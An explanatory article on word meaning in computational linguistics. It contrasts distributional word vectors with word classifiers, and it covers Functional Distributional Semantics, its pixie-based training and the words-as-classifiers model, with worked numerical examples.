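# Word Meanings as Classifiers or as Vectors: Which Can Be Inspected?

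## What do a word vector and a word classifier each say about a word?

Most language software stores the meaning of a word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the texts in which the word occurs. A smaller line of research stores it as a binary classifier, a function that takes the features of a thing and returns the probability that the word is true of it. A program can learn either one from the same corpus (a large body of text), and both are stored as numbers. Researchers who favour classifiers hold that a person can interpret a classifier in the terms of logic and of formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that analyses meaning with logical tools, and cannot interpret a vector that way. They see this as an advantage that has little to do with benchmark scores. The disagreement goes back to two ideas of what a word's meaning is, one tied to how people use the word and the other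 to what the word is true of.

### Meaning from the company a word keeps

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris stated it early and carefully. His *Distributional Structure* (1954) compares *oculist*, *eye-doctor* and *lawyer*. The first two occur in almost the same sentences, except in unusual cases, such as a sentence explaining that an oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name. *Lawyer* shares far fewer sentences with either. For example, people mention having had their eyes examined by the same oculist for twenty years, but they rarely say this of a lawyer.

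Harris was explicit that the comparison depends on how often such an environment occurs with each word, not on whether the sentence is true. The sentence about eyes might be true of some lawyer, but that would not affect the comparison. He thought the difference between two words' environments corresponds roughly to the difference between their meanings, but he did not think a list of environments could fully define either meaning.

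The simplest way to turn the idea into numbers is to count. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, take a window of four words on either side of each occurrence of a word. In "is traditionally followed by cherry pie, a traditional dessert", the word *cherry* earns one count for *pie*, one for *a* and none for *computer*. Over the whole of a Wikipedia corpus the counts for four words and three of their neighbours come out like this:

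| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

Each row is a count vector. A full vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often between 10,000 and 50,000 words, and most of the entries are zero.

To compare two rows, programs usually compute the cosine of the angle between them:

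cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the entries column by column and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, which keeps frequent words from looking alike merely because all their counts are large. For *cherry* and *information*, the dot product is 442×5 + 8×3982 + 2×3325 = 40,716. The lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.018, close to 0, the minimum for vectors of counts. For *digital* and *information*, the cosine is 0.996, close to the maximum of 1.

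That result is sensible, but the same calculation for *cherry* and *strawberry* gives more than 0.999 on these three columns, even though no fruit is both. A high cosine shows that two words occur in similar contexts. They might do so because they name the same things, different things of one kind, or things that people merely tend to mention together, and the cosine does not distinguish these cases.

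Dense vectors, also called embeddings, have replaced counts in most applications. They are much shorter, with about 50 to 1,000 numbers, few of them zero. Word2vec, a program for making them, starts each word with random numbers and then trains by predicting whether a given word is likely to appear near another, such as *apricot*. *Jam*, from a phrase like "tablespoon of apricot jam", serves as a right answer, and a randomly drawn word, perhaps *aardvark*, serves as a wrong one. The program takes the dot product of the two words' vectors and turns it into a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the vectors until real neighbours score high and random ones low. After training, people keep the vectors and drop the prediction task. Jurafsky and Martin report that dense vectors beat sparse counts on every language-processing task, possibly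 because they handle synonyms better. In a count table, the columns for *car* and *automobile* are unrelated. But the numbers in a dense vector have no column headings. Anyone can read the 442 in the table above as the number of times *pie* appeared near *cherry*, whereas the seventeenth number in a word2vec vector stands for nothing in particular.

Large language models still use word vectors. In *Distributional Semantics*, an entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Boleda (2026) describes the token embeddings at the bottom of such a model (one vector for each word or piece of a word) as effectively its lexicon. People also use words to refer to particular things. In Boleda's example, someone says "The cat is sleeping" one afternoon, and *cat* refers to a particular animal, Lola. Models that combine vision and language can imitate this to some extent, for instance by captioning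 photographs accurately, but Boleda lists reference among the unresolved problems.

### Meaning from what a word is true of

Truth-conditional semantics explains the meaning of words and sentences by the conditions under which they are true. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (Emerson, 2020), a survey by a leading advocate of word classifiers, says that understanding a language means knowing how to evaluate whether a sentence is true or false in any given situation.

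The formal version starts with a miniature world of entities, also called individuals, such as Lola, a pepper and a chair. Events are entities too, so a verb such as *chase* can be true of a particular chasing. The meaning of a content word is a predicate, which is true or false of each entity, and the set of entities it is true of is its extension. Logic then determines whether a sentence is true. For example, "Some peppers are red" is true in the miniature world if the extensions of *pepper* and *red* share at least one member.

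One can write a predicate as a set, by listing its extension, or as a function that takes an entity and returns true or false. If entities have no features, it is trivial to convert between the two. Emerson, in his thesis *Functional Distributional Semantics*, observes that they can look very different once entities have features. For example, a function of shape, colour and other features also applies to an apple nobody has seen before, which a list would not include.

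A word classifier is a function of this second sort, but it gives a probability instead of true or false. Emerson and Copestake (2016), in a paper also called *Functional Distributional Semantics*, interpret the probability as how likely a speaker is to judge that the word applies. Speakers disagree about borderline cases, and one speaker's judgment may change from day to day. For example, *cup* applies less well as a vessel gets wider. The probabilities do not have to add up to 1 across entities. Green, yellow, orange and red bell peppers can all score near 1 for *bell pepper*, because each is a good example of one. In a distribution over what a pepper is likely to look like, the probabilities of the different colours would have to add up to 1.

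### An example with four things

Suppose that three features describe everything in a small world: whether a thing is round, whether it is red and whether it is edible, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The world contains a red apple, a green apple, a red ball and a carrot. The classifier for *apple* has a weight for each feature and a constant, the bias:

P(*apple* is true) = σ(4 × round + 1 × red + 6 × edible − 8)

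For the red apple, the sum is 4 + 1 + 6 − 8 = 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95. The green apple doesn't get the 1 for redness, so its sum is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. The sum is −3 for the ball and −2 for the carrot. The other two words in the vocabulary are *red*, which has a weight of 6 on the feature red and a bias of −3, and *food*, which has a weight of 6 on edible and a bias of −2.

| | round | red | edible | *apple* | *red* | *food* |
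|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red apple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| green apple | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| red ball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| carrot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

If we count any of these numbers above one half as true, the extension of *apple* is the two apples, and the extension of *food* is the two apples and the carrot. Every apple in this world is therefore food, but not all food is apples. The extensions of *apple* and *red* share a member, so some apples are red, but not all of them are.

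The weights show that edibility counts most towards being an apple and redness hardly at all. A thing needs more than 8 points to overcome the bias of −8, and it can only get them by being both round and edible (redness plus edibility makes 7). So the classifier amounts to "round and edible", with a slight preference for red. This is a poor definition of an apple, because an orange has the same features as the green apple (round, edible and not red) and so gets the same score of 0.88. We can find this mistake by reading the weights, without running the classifier on an orange.

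The 442 in the count vector for *cherry* is a readable fact about English text. But unlike a classifier, the vector doesn't take an object as input, so it can't be used to decide whether a small red fruit on a table is a cherry.

Even if words and things are put in the same space, a word needs more than a point to determine which things it is true of. Suppose the word *apple* is the point (1, ½, 1), halfway between the two apples. Both apples are 0.5 away from it, and the ball and the carrot are about 1.12 away, so a rule that a word is true of anything within 0.6 sorts all four correctly. If *food* is at (½, ½, 1), the three edible things are about 0.71 away and the ball is 1.22 away. The same rule would count none of them as food, so *food* needs its own cut-off. But a point with its own cut-off defines a region, and checking whether a thing falls inside a region is classification. Emerson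 argues more generally that something beyond points has to connect words and entities, whether they share one space or live in two, and he proposes regions or classifiers.

The example is easy to read, however, because a person named the features by hand, not because it uses classifiers. Word vectors can be made readable in the same way. *Non-distributional Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui and Dyer, 2015) built vectors from hand-made resources such as WordNet, a database of word senses and the relations between them. Each dimension has a known interpretation because it is a linguistic feature that a word either has or lacks. The vectors are about 99.9 per cent zeros, and their results were competitive with those of ordinary distributional vectors.

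Classifiers learned from text have no such labels to start from. Emerson (2020) notes in *Autoencoding Pixies* that the features of entities in his model are all latent, meaning that the model infers them during training and nobody observed or named them. Renaming the columns in the example "feature 1", "feature 2" and "feature 3" leaves the scores and extensions unchanged, so every apple is still food. But a reader can no longer interpret the weights as "round and edible" or see the problem with oranges.

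### Three tests of inspection

The renamed columns show that a representation can be open to inspection in one respect and closed in another. A comparison of vectors with classifiers therefore needs more than one test, and a representation is inspectable in the full sense only if it passes all of these:

1. Its parts are readable. A person can state what each number stands for and what would change if it were larger. Count vectors pass, with the proviso that their numbers stand for neighbouring words and not for properties of things.
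2. It combines by logical rules. Given the representations of *red* and *apple*, the operations of logic (*and*, *or*, *not*, *some*, *every*) produce that of *red and an apple* without further training. One can add two word vectors together, but Emerson and Copestake object that such operations have no clear counterpart in formal semantics.
3. It answers questions about what it represents. Is the word true of this thing? Is everything that is an apple also food? The answer has to come from a calculation that someone can state in advance. Researchers can also train a small extra classifier, called a probe, on finished vectors to see whether it recovers the answer, but success then shows only that the information was recoverable.

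The *apple* classifier passes all three tests once its features are named, at least when the threshold between true and false is a probability of one half. Combining the probabilities themselves requires more care.

The case for classifiers rests mostly on the second and third of these tests. Emerson argues that vectors are hard to interpret semantically because they draw no "clear distinction" between a word and what it refers to. In his thesis he says more bluntly that with vectors there is "no way to talk about truth". Functional Distributional Semantics, the framework that he and Copestake developed for learning classifiers from parsed text, separates words from the entities they refer to. It represents an entity as a feature vector, called a pixie, and a word as a function over pixies. *Learning Functional Distributional Semantics with Visual Data* (2022) draws the same contrast with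 other distributional models and describes this framework as "interpretable in formal semantic terms".

*Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (Quigley, 2026) is a mathematical study of how much information about truth a vector can carry. Quigley notes that the vocabulary of a language model and the entities of a formal model are different objects. The single English word *apple*, for example, applies to many apples. To treat the rows of an embedding table as entities, Quigley has to stipulate that each word names exactly one thing.

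One objection is that a classifier's weights are also a vector. The computer stores only (4, 1, 6, −8) for *apple*, and word2vec's vectors are themselves the weights of a classifier trained to guess which words occur near each other. The words-as-classifiers model, which trains a classifier for each word on objects that people have described, offers one reply. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (2025) reports that the model's developers identify a word's intension (roughly, its sense, as opposed to the things it picks out) with the weights together with the act of applying them. On that view, the numbers are only part of the meaning, which also depends on what they are applied to. Word2vec applies its numbers to other words to get the probability that two words occur near each other, while the *apple* classifier applies its four numbers to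 objects such as a carrot or a ball.

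## How are word classifiers learned from text alone?

The *apple* classifier in the example took its inputs from a table of four things and their features. A corpus has no such table, so a program that learns classifiers from text has to infer the features of things as well as which words are true of them. Functional Distributional Semantics infers both together. Emerson and Copestake assume that every sentence is true of some unrecorded situation, and that each content word in it describes one entity in that situation. Training searches for the pixies (the feature vectors of those entities) and the word classifiers that together make the corpus most probable.

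Other kinds of data make this easier, because with text every pixie is latent. *Learning Functional Distributional Semantics with Visual Data* trains on annotated images, where an image-recognition network supplies the pixies.

### What the program reads

The program reads graphs that a parser has made from sentences. The graph for "Every picture tells a story" is:

picture ←ARG1— tell —ARG2→ story

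Each node is a content word. The ARG1 link leads from the verb to whatever does the telling, and the ARG2 link leads to what it tells. "The story was told by a picture" has the same graph, because the links record who did what and ignore word order. The format is called Dependency Minimal Recursion Semantics, and a complete graph in it also has nodes for *every* and *a*, which makes it convertible into a formula of logic. Emerson (2022), in *Learning meaning in a logically structured model*, a set of lecture slides, gives a formula for this sentence that is equivalent to:

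∀x: picture(x) ⇒ ∃z ∃y [ARG1(y, x) ∧ tell(y) ∧ ARG2(y, z) ∧ story(z)]

"Every picture tells a story" means that for every picture x, there is a telling y and a story z such that x does the telling and z is what it tells. The telling has its own variable because events count as entities. Training leaves out *every* and *a*, so the program treats the sentence as if it were "Some picture tells some story".

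The graphs come from WikiWoods, a parsed copy of the English Wikipedia of July 2008 with 55 million sentences and about 900 million words. Emerson and Copestake kept only verbs with a noun as ARG1, ARG2 or both. They dropped pronouns, proper names and any graph with a word that occurred fewer than five times. This left 31 million graphs:

| Links present | Graphs (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
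| ARG2 only | 14.9 | 48% |
| ARG1 and ARG2 | 10.1 | 32% |
| ARG1 only | 6.3 | 20% |

These graphs contain 72 million word occurrences, about 8 per cent of the original text, and 88,526 different words. Only a third of the graphs have the full shape of the picture example.

Unlike word2vec, these classifiers therefore need slightly more than text. Nobody labels any entities, but the parser relies on the English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar that linguists wrote by hand, and on a smaller set of parses that people checked.

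### A situation, its truths and one word for each entity

The model is generative, meaning that it describes a process that could have produced the data. It takes the shape of a graph as given, with labelled links and blank nodes, and fills in the words in three steps:

1. It draws a situation, which consists of one pixie for each node. In the example, x is the pixie for the picture, y for the telling and z for the story. Linked pixies depend on each other, since some kinds of thing tell stories and others do not.
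2. For each pixie, every word in the vocabulary comes out true or false, with the probability that the word's classifier gives. *Picture* and *object* might both come out true of x, and *democracy* false.
3. For each pixie, the model utters one of the words that came out true.

The corpus contains only the words from the third step. Everything else is latent, including the truth value of each word the writer could have used but didn't.

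Emerson calls the part that draws situations the world model and the set of classifiers the lexical model. Emerson and Copestake separate the two because the same situation can be described in many ways. The separation also helps with verbs. Suppose dogs chase cats and cats chase mice, but dogs don't chase mice. If *chase* is a single vector, it isn't clear where to store that restriction. With pixies, *chase* can be true of two different kinds of event, one that goes with a dog and a cat and another with a cat and a mouse.

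### The world model

A pixie is a list of D numbers, called units. Exactly C of them are 1 (active) and the rest are 0. The name comes from "pixel", because a pixie is one point in the space of possible feature combinations. Two individuals with the same features share a pixie, so a pixie is not an individual, as Emerson and Copestake (2017) point out in *Variational Inference for Logical Inference*.

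The world model gives each situation s an energy E(s), and situations with low energy are more probable:

P(s) = exp(−E(s)) / K

Here exp is the exponential function, and K is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible situations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the picture example, the energy is:

−E(s) = Σ Aᵢⱼ yᵢ xⱼ + Σ Bᵢⱼ yᵢ zⱼ

The first sum runs over all pairs of a unit i in the telling pixie y and a unit j in the picture pixie x. Units are 0 or 1, so the product yᵢ xⱼ is 1, and the pair contributes its weight Aᵢⱼ, only if both units are active. The second sum does the same for the telling and the story. The weights A are for ARG1 links and the weights B are for ARG2 links, and every graph in the corpus uses the same two tables. The 2016 version also has a bias for each unit, which makes the unit more or less likely to be active regardless of its links.

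Suppose that pixies have four units, two of them active, and that the telling is (1, 0, 1, 0). Suppose also that the only nonzero weights in A are A₁₁ = 2 and A₁₂ = 1. If the picture is (1, 1, 0, 0), the first sum is 2 + 1 = 3. If the picture is (0, 0, 1, 1), the first sum is 0. With everything else equal, the first situation is e³, or about 20, times as probable as the second. We can find this ratio without knowing K, because K divides both probabilities.

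This kind of model is a Cardinality Restricted Boltzmann Machine, where "cardinality" refers to the fixed number of active units. An ordinary Restricted Boltzmann Machine has weights between a layer of observed units and a layer of hidden units. Emerson and Copestake put the weights between the units of linked pixies instead.

Emerson's thesis gives two reasons for making pixies sparse and binary. There are only finitely many binary vectors of a given length, which makes it easier to define a joint distribution over several pixies. Sparse vectors had also worked well in other language software and made features easier to interpret. But with 1,000 units and 40 active, there are still about 10⁷² possible pixies. A situation with three of them has more than 10²⁰⁰ possible values, so no computer can calculate K by summing over them all.

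### The lexical model

The classifier for a word, which Emerson and Copestake call its semantic function, has one weight vᵢ for each unit:

t(x) = σ(v·x) = σ(Σ vᵢ xᵢ)

Since units are 0 or 1, v·x is the sum of the word's weights on the active units of the pixie x. Apart from the bias, the formula is the same as for *apple*. The 2016 model includes a bias, and the thesis version needs one because its weights can't be negative, so without a bias σ(v·x) would never be below one half. Emerson leaves the bias out of the 2020 formula. If weights can be negative, a separate bias is unnecessary, because every pixie has exactly C active units and subtracting a/C from every weight has the same effect as a bias of −a.

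The last formula gives the probability of uttering the word r for the pixie x:

P(r | x) = tᵣ(x) / Σ tᵣ′(x)

The sum in the denominator runs over every word r′ in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary were only *picture*, *photograph* and *story*, with truth probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.01 for some pixie, the model would generate them with probabilities of about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.01. The model's second step makes each word either true or false of the pixie, but averaging over every combination of truth values would take too long, so the implementation uses the probabilities directly. The 2016 version also multiplies each truth value by the word's frequency in the corpus.

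This very simple theory of speech leaves out the speaker's intentions and other features of the conversation, which Emerson and Copestake acknowledge may affect the choice among true words. A person who sees a dog will usually say *dog*, though *animal* is just as true. In the model, only word frequency can explain this preference, unless training lowers the truth value of *animal* for dogs.

### How a sentence changes the weights

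Training adjusts the weights to make the observed graphs more probable. For a weight in the world model, the direction of the change is:

change in Aᵢⱼ ∝ (average of yᵢ xⱼ given the observed words) − (average of yᵢ xⱼ with no words given)

Training compares how often a weight's two units are active together, on average, in situations that could explain real sentences and in situations that the world model generates freely. The weight grows if the average is higher for the explanations, and it stops changing when the two averages match.

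The program updates the classifiers in a similar way. When the word in the corpus is *picture*, it raises the weights of *picture* on the units that are probably active in x. It lowers other words' weights on those units, mainly for words the model would have been likely to produce instead.

This procedure doesn't check sentences against the world, so a false sentence in Wikipedia affects the classifiers as much as a true one. Like word vectors, the classifiers get their content from the contexts in which words appear. If the corpus describes pictures, novels and films as telling stories, their pixies all have to fit the ARG1 position of "tell". The pixies will then tend to share active units, and the classifiers for the three words will tend to have similar weights.

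The model can represent two words as similar but never true of the same thing. However, its training data contain no direct evidence of when to do so. No dog is a cat, but dogs and cats appear in many of the same contexts, and the graphs never indicate whether two words describe the same individual. Emerson suggests in his thesis that a program could look for this evidence by tracking which words in a text refer to the same thing, since *cat* and *dog* would never do so, even when they occur close together. He left this to future work.

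### Training by sampling

Both averages in the formula cover too many situations to calculate, so in 2016 Emerson and Copestake estimated them from samples. They drew the samples using Markov Chain Monte Carlo, which starts from a random value and changes it in small steps until the values it produces follow the desired distribution.

For each word occurrence in the training data, the program keeps one guess at the pixie the word describes. To update the guess for *picture*, it picks an active unit to switch off and an inactive one to switch on. It compares the two pixies by how well each fits the telling and how true *picture* is of each. If the new pixie is more probable, the program adopts it. If it is 0.3 times as probable, the program adopts it with a probability of 0.3. K cancels out of this comparison, as it did in the example with four units.

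The denominator of the utterance formula does not cancel, because it differs from pixie to pixie. It measures how many words are true of the pixie, so a pixie explains *picture* better when few other words are true of it. Adding up 88,526 truth values at every step would be too slow, so Emerson and Copestake approximate the denominator from the average weights of all words.

The program also needs situations drawn without any sentence for the second average, so it keeps a stock of imaginary ones and refreshes them after each change to the weights. It then samples imaginary words for the guessed pixies to determine which classifiers to weaken. These words serve much the same purpose as the randomly drawn *aardvark* in word2vec.

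Emerson and Copestake (2017) give two reasons why this is slow. The chain has to take many steps before its samples are any use, and many samples are needed because values that jump between 0 and 1 make the estimates noisy. They replaced sampling with a direct approximation called mean-field variational inference. Instead of guessing a definite pixie, the program gives each unit its own probability qᵢ of being active. For a single pixie of which one word is known to be true, the update is:

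qᵢ = 1 / (1 + ((D − C)/C) × (t₋ / t₊))

Here t₊ is the probability that the word is true when unit i is on, and t₋ is the probability that it is true when the unit is off. With 1,000 units and 40 active, (D − C)/C is 24. If the unit makes no difference to whether the word is true, qᵢ is 1/25, or 0.04, which is the probability that a unit chosen at random is on. If the word is 100 times as likely to be true with the unit on, qᵢ rises to about 0.81. The program repeats the update across all the units until the probabilities settle, and together they describe a typical pixie for that word. When the pixie is linked to others, an extra term accounts for them.

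With faster training, these classifiers did nearly as well as word vectors on tests of word similarity, which suggests that the 2016 training method had limited the model's performance.

### Where the weights start

Training from random weights was also slow. Two words in a sentence influence each other only through at least two latent pixies, and Emerson and Copestake suspect that the same units come to represent unrelated kinds of word early in training. For their 2016 model, they therefore took the initial classifier weights from word2vec vectors, which they had trained on the same verbs and nouns and then made sparse.

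From 2017 they used sparse co-occurrence vectors instead, and Emerson did the same in 2020. A program assigns each context at random to one of the dimensions, so that each dimension holds the total count for several contexts. It then converts the counts into scores of positive pointwise mutual information:

max(0, log(P(word, context) / (P(word) × P(context))))

The score is positive if the word and the context occur together more often than chance would predict, and zero otherwise.

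So the classifiers begin as distributional vectors. At that stage, each weight represents the word's association with a random set of contexts. But training changes the weights, and nothing ensures that they keep this meaning.

### The Pixie Autoencoder

The 2017 method still needs many updates for each new graph. Emerson's 2020 Pixie Autoencoder adds an encoder, a neural network that predicts the unit probabilities in one pass. This is called amortised inference, because the work of training the encoder is spread over all the graphs it later processes. The world model and the classifiers serve as the decoder, which goes from pixies back to words.

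Consider "The child cut the cake" and "The gardener cut the grass". One event involves a knife and the other probably a lawnmower, so the two cuttings should get different pixies even though the verb is the same. The encoder needs to use the rest of the graph, and it does this by graph convolution. Each node starts with an embedding of its word, and each layer computes a new vector for a node from its own vector and those of its neighbours. For the telling in the picture example, one layer computes:

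new h(tell) = f(S·h(tell) + P·h(picture) + Q·h(story))

Here h is a node's current vector; S, P and Q are tables of weights; and f is a nonlinear function, which lets stacked layers do more than a single layer could. S applies to the node itself, P to a neighbour along an ARG1 link and Q to a neighbour along an ARG2 link. Links followed in the opposite direction have their own tables. The encoder has two layers, the minimum needed for *story* to influence the pixie for the picture, since the two nodes are two links apart. The second layer ends in a sigmoid, so its outputs are the probabilities qᵢ. If they add up to more than C, the program scales them down.

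Emerson trains the encoder to approximate the distribution over situations that the generative model implies for each graph. The encoder might predict the pixie for *picture* from that word alone and ignore the context, so Emerson hides some words at random during training. The model might also keep all truth values close to 0, because the utterance formula depends only on the words' truth values relative to each other, so he adds the observed word's own truth value to the training objective.

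When a pixie is uncertain, a word's total weight on it has a mean m and a variance s². Emerson approximates the word's average probability of truth as σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)), because σ(m) would ignore the variance. For a mean of 3, this gives 0.95 with no variance and 0.81 with a variance of 8. The second value is closer to one half, as it should be when the program is less sure about the entity.

The encoder can't supply the second average in the training formula, which is taken with no words given, because one predicted situation can't represent every situation possible under the world model. Emerson instead takes the encoder's prediction for a sentence, such as one about a gardener cutting grass, and adjusts it towards situations that are plausible under the world model alone, without the words. This introduces some bias, but it makes training more stable than a small number of random samples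 would. He first trained the encoder on the initial classifiers and world model, then trained all three together.

### From three words to whole sentences

All these models learned from a verb and at most two nouns. In *Functional Distributional Semantics at Scale*, Lo, Cheng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt much of the framework to extend it to longer sentences.

One obstacle was that the world model uses the same ARG1 weights for every word, though ARG1 plays different roles. It is the thing that breaks in "The window broke", the one who breaks something in "The boy broke the window", and the thing described when the word is an adjective. The other obstacle was the amount of computation. Adding up K was already impossible for three binary pixies, and the approximations need more computation as graphs grow. Continuous pixies with a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions)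 would avoid that sum, but the time needed grows with the cube of the number of words.

Lo and colleagues made pixies lists of 300 ordinary real numbers and removed the links between them. Information about who did what moved into the lexical model, where a word now has a classifier for each of its argument roles as well as one for the entity it describes. "A picture tells a story" becomes three claims:

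P(true) = t_tell(y) × t_tell,1(y, x) × t_tell,2(y, z)

The first factor is the probability that y is a telling, the second that x is its ARG1, and the third that z is its ARG2. For "A story is told", the program leaves out the second factor. Each verb can now have its own requirements for its arguments, and the same scheme works for adjectives and adverbs. The new classifiers are still simple. For example, t_tell,1 adds together a score for y, a score for x and a bias, then applies the sigmoid. As Lo and colleagues acknowledge, this allows very little interaction between the two pixies.

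They also changed the training objective. For each observed word, the program draws 32 random words and adjusts the weights so that the observed word is probably true of the inferred pixie and the random ones are probably false. This objective applies directly to truth values, so the model can no longer satisfy it by keeping them all near 0. But it departs from the generative model and assumes that a random word is usually false of a given entity. That is reasonable for *aardvark* but less so for *object*, which is treated as false of a picture whenever it is one of the random words.

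The encoder also became simpler. It averages one embedding for each word in the sentence, chosen by how that word relates to the target word. Words with no direct link to the target get a special label, so they can still contribute information about the topic. From the average, the encoder computes a mean and a variance for the pixie.

Lo and colleagues dropped almost all of the world model. They tried a standard bell curve as the background distribution for pixies, but it always made results on their development data worse, so they kept only a term that stops the variances from becoming extreme. The 2023 model therefore has no learned part that rates how plausible a situation is apart from the words that describe it.

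In return, the program could learn from 254 million word occurrences in 36 million sentences, up from 72 million occurrences. It trained 60,081 classifiers for 41,046 words. One run of the better-performing version took about 1,260 hours of graphics-processor time. The program still skips pronouns, proper names, prepositions and quantifiers such as *every*.

In a follow-up, *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications*, Lo, Lam and colleagues (2023) restore *every* for simple sentences. They observe that the earlier training treats each word as describing a single point in the space of pixies, while "every dog barks" is about a whole region. They add a term that pushes the region where *dog* is true inside the region of things that bark. They also treat randomly altered sentences, such as "every cat barks", as false.

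### Which parts have a logical role

Emerson and Copestake started from formal semantics, so they could assign a role to most parts of the model before training it. The table lists the parts of the 2020 version.

| Part of the model | Role in logic |
|---|---|
| Pixie | Stands for an entity, through its features |
| Single unit of a pixie | None beyond being some feature, which nobody has named |
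| Semantic function | A predicate, with probabilities in place of true and false |
| ARG1 and ARG2 links | Relations between an event and its participants |
| World-model weights | None in a formula; they determine which situations are probable |
| Utterance probabilities | None; they describe a speaker's choice among true words |
| Encoder's word embeddings and inner layer | None |
| Encoder's output | An estimate of the pixies, given the sentence |

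In the 2023 version, the classifiers for argument roles take over the job of the links.

Emerson states that the encoder's intermediate vectors do not directly correspond to variables in the generative model, and that the encoder does not directly represent truth values. The trained system therefore has both classifier weights and an ordinary encoder embedding for a word like *cut*. It uses both kinds of representation to judge whether the gardener's cutting was also a mowing. The encoder estimates the pixie for the cutting from the whole sentence, and the classifier for *mow* then gives the probability that the word is true of that pixie. The whole classification step has a logical interpretation, but only the result of the encoding step does. Since the generative model defines the right answer independently of the encoder, a researcher who cannot interpret the encoder's layers could still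 check its estimate against slower methods such as sampling.

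## How are word classifiers learned from objects people refer to?

If a person describes an object in front of a camera, a program can measure the object instead of inferring a latent pixie from the sentence. The training data are pairs of a description and the object it describes. Researchers began with positions on a board and moved on to puzzle pieces and photographs. As the objects became more realistic, the features used to represent them no longer had names.

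### A classifier for *right*

Staffan Larsson's *Formal Semantics for Perceptual Classification* (published online in 2013) gives a very small example. Two players, A and B, face a board. A places an object on it and says "left" or "right", and B checks whether the word fits the object's position. If it doesn't, B assumes A used the word correctly and adjusts B's own classifier.

The classifier is a perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. The inputs are the object's two coordinates, measured from the centre of the board. Larsson (2020), in *Discrete and Probabilistic Classifier-based Semantics*, gives *right* a weight of 0.800 on the horizontal coordinate and 0.010 on the vertical, with a threshold of 0.090. An object at (0.900, 0.100) scores 0.800 × 0.900 + 0.010 × 0.100 = 0.721, so B accepts that it is to the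 right.

The horizontal coordinate counts eighty times as much as the vertical one, which is roughly what *right* ought to mean. Larsson (2016), in *Connecting Language, Perception and Interaction using Type Theory with Records*, a set of lecture slides, shows how a correction changes the weights. The rule is:

change in wᵢ = η × (correct answer − B's answer) × xᵢ

Answers are 1 for yes and 0 for no, xᵢ is one of the object's coordinates, and η sets the step size. In the example, A says "right" of an object that B's classifier rejects, and the weights become 0.808 and 0.200. The vertical coordinate now counts about a quarter as much as the horizontal one. The classifier will therefore accept an object that is neither left nor right of the centre if its vertical coordinate is above 0.45, because 0.200 × 0.45 equals the threshold. As with the orange and the *apple* classifier, we can find this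 mistake by reading the weights.

Larsson wanted to use such classifiers within formal semantics and chose Type Theory with Records. Its basic statements are judgements that a thing or situation is of a certain type, and it stores information in records, which are lists of labelled fields. The record for *right* has fields for the classifier, its weights and threshold, the word's interpretation, and what the context must supply (an object and its position). A plain perceptron returns 1 or 0, but this classifier returns a formula, either right(obj45) or its negation, so logical rules can be applied to its output as to any other formula.

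The record also makes learning possible. In the tradition that goes back to the logician Richard Montague, the meaning of *dog* is the set of all dogs. Larsson objects that such a theory has no separate intension, such as a classifier's weights, for training to modify.

Larsson defines the classifier's function outside the type theory, so any kind of classifier can be used, including a neural network. The formula right(obj45) looks the same whichever classifier produced it, so a readable output doesn't guarantee a readable classifier. Larsson acknowledges in his slides that the low-level features classifiers learn on their own "may not necessarily make sense to us".

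These classifiers still learn from the context in which a word is used, but that context is now a perceived object rather than other words. For this reason, Larsson, Ghanimifard and Dobnik (2016), in *Compositionality for Classifiers*, call perceptual meanings "essentially distributional in nature".

### One classifier for each word

Larsson wrote the classifiers by hand and did not test them on real data. Kennington and Schlangen (2015), in *Simple Learning and Compositional Application of Perceptually Grounded Word Meanings*, trained theirs on recorded speech. They put 36 puzzle pieces on a table under a camera, and a screen showed the participant which piece to describe. The program learned from the descriptions as follows:

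1. It pairs each word of a description with the features of the piece described. If someone says "the red cross", that piece becomes a positive example for both *red* and *cross*.
2. It pairs the same words with another piece from the table, chosen at random, as a negative example.
3. For each word, it trains a logistic regression, σ(w·x + b), to tell the positives from the negatives. This is the same kind of function as the *apple* classifier.

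The negative examples are sometimes wrong, since the other piece may also be red. Kennington and Schlangen accept these errors because training still works as long as they don't happen too often.

To find the piece that a new description refers to, the program applies each word's classifier to every piece on the table, rescales each word's scores to add up to 1, and averages each piece's scores over the words. Kennington and Schlangen treat the classifier as the word's intension and the rescaled scores as its extension on that table. Because the rescaled scores add up to 1, two green pieces would get only about one half each for "green", so the scores before rescaling are the better guide to whether a word is true of a piece.

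Nine German speakers gave 870 usable descriptions. In the best condition, the program found the right piece 65 per cent of the time, even though the speech recogniser had an error rate of 65 per cent. The camera typically detected 32 pieces, so guessing would succeed 3 per cent of the time.

This experiment uses only named features: colour values, position, distance from the centre and number of edges. Kennington and Schlangen checked *Ecke* ("corner") by holding everything except position constant and plotting the classifier's probability for every point on the table. It was high near the edges, especially in the four corners, and very low in the middle. The classifier for *grün* ("green") responded to green and was largely unaffected by position, but it was not perfect because the training pieces did not cover every combination of colour and shape.

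### From puzzle pieces to photographs

Schlangen, Zarrieß and Kennington (2016) named the method in *Resolving References to Objects in Photographs using the Words-As-Classifiers Model* and applied it to three collections of photographs. People had described marked regions of the photographs, for example as "brown shirt guy on right". The program had to choose the described region from those in the photograph, and this time it multiplied the words' scores to do so.

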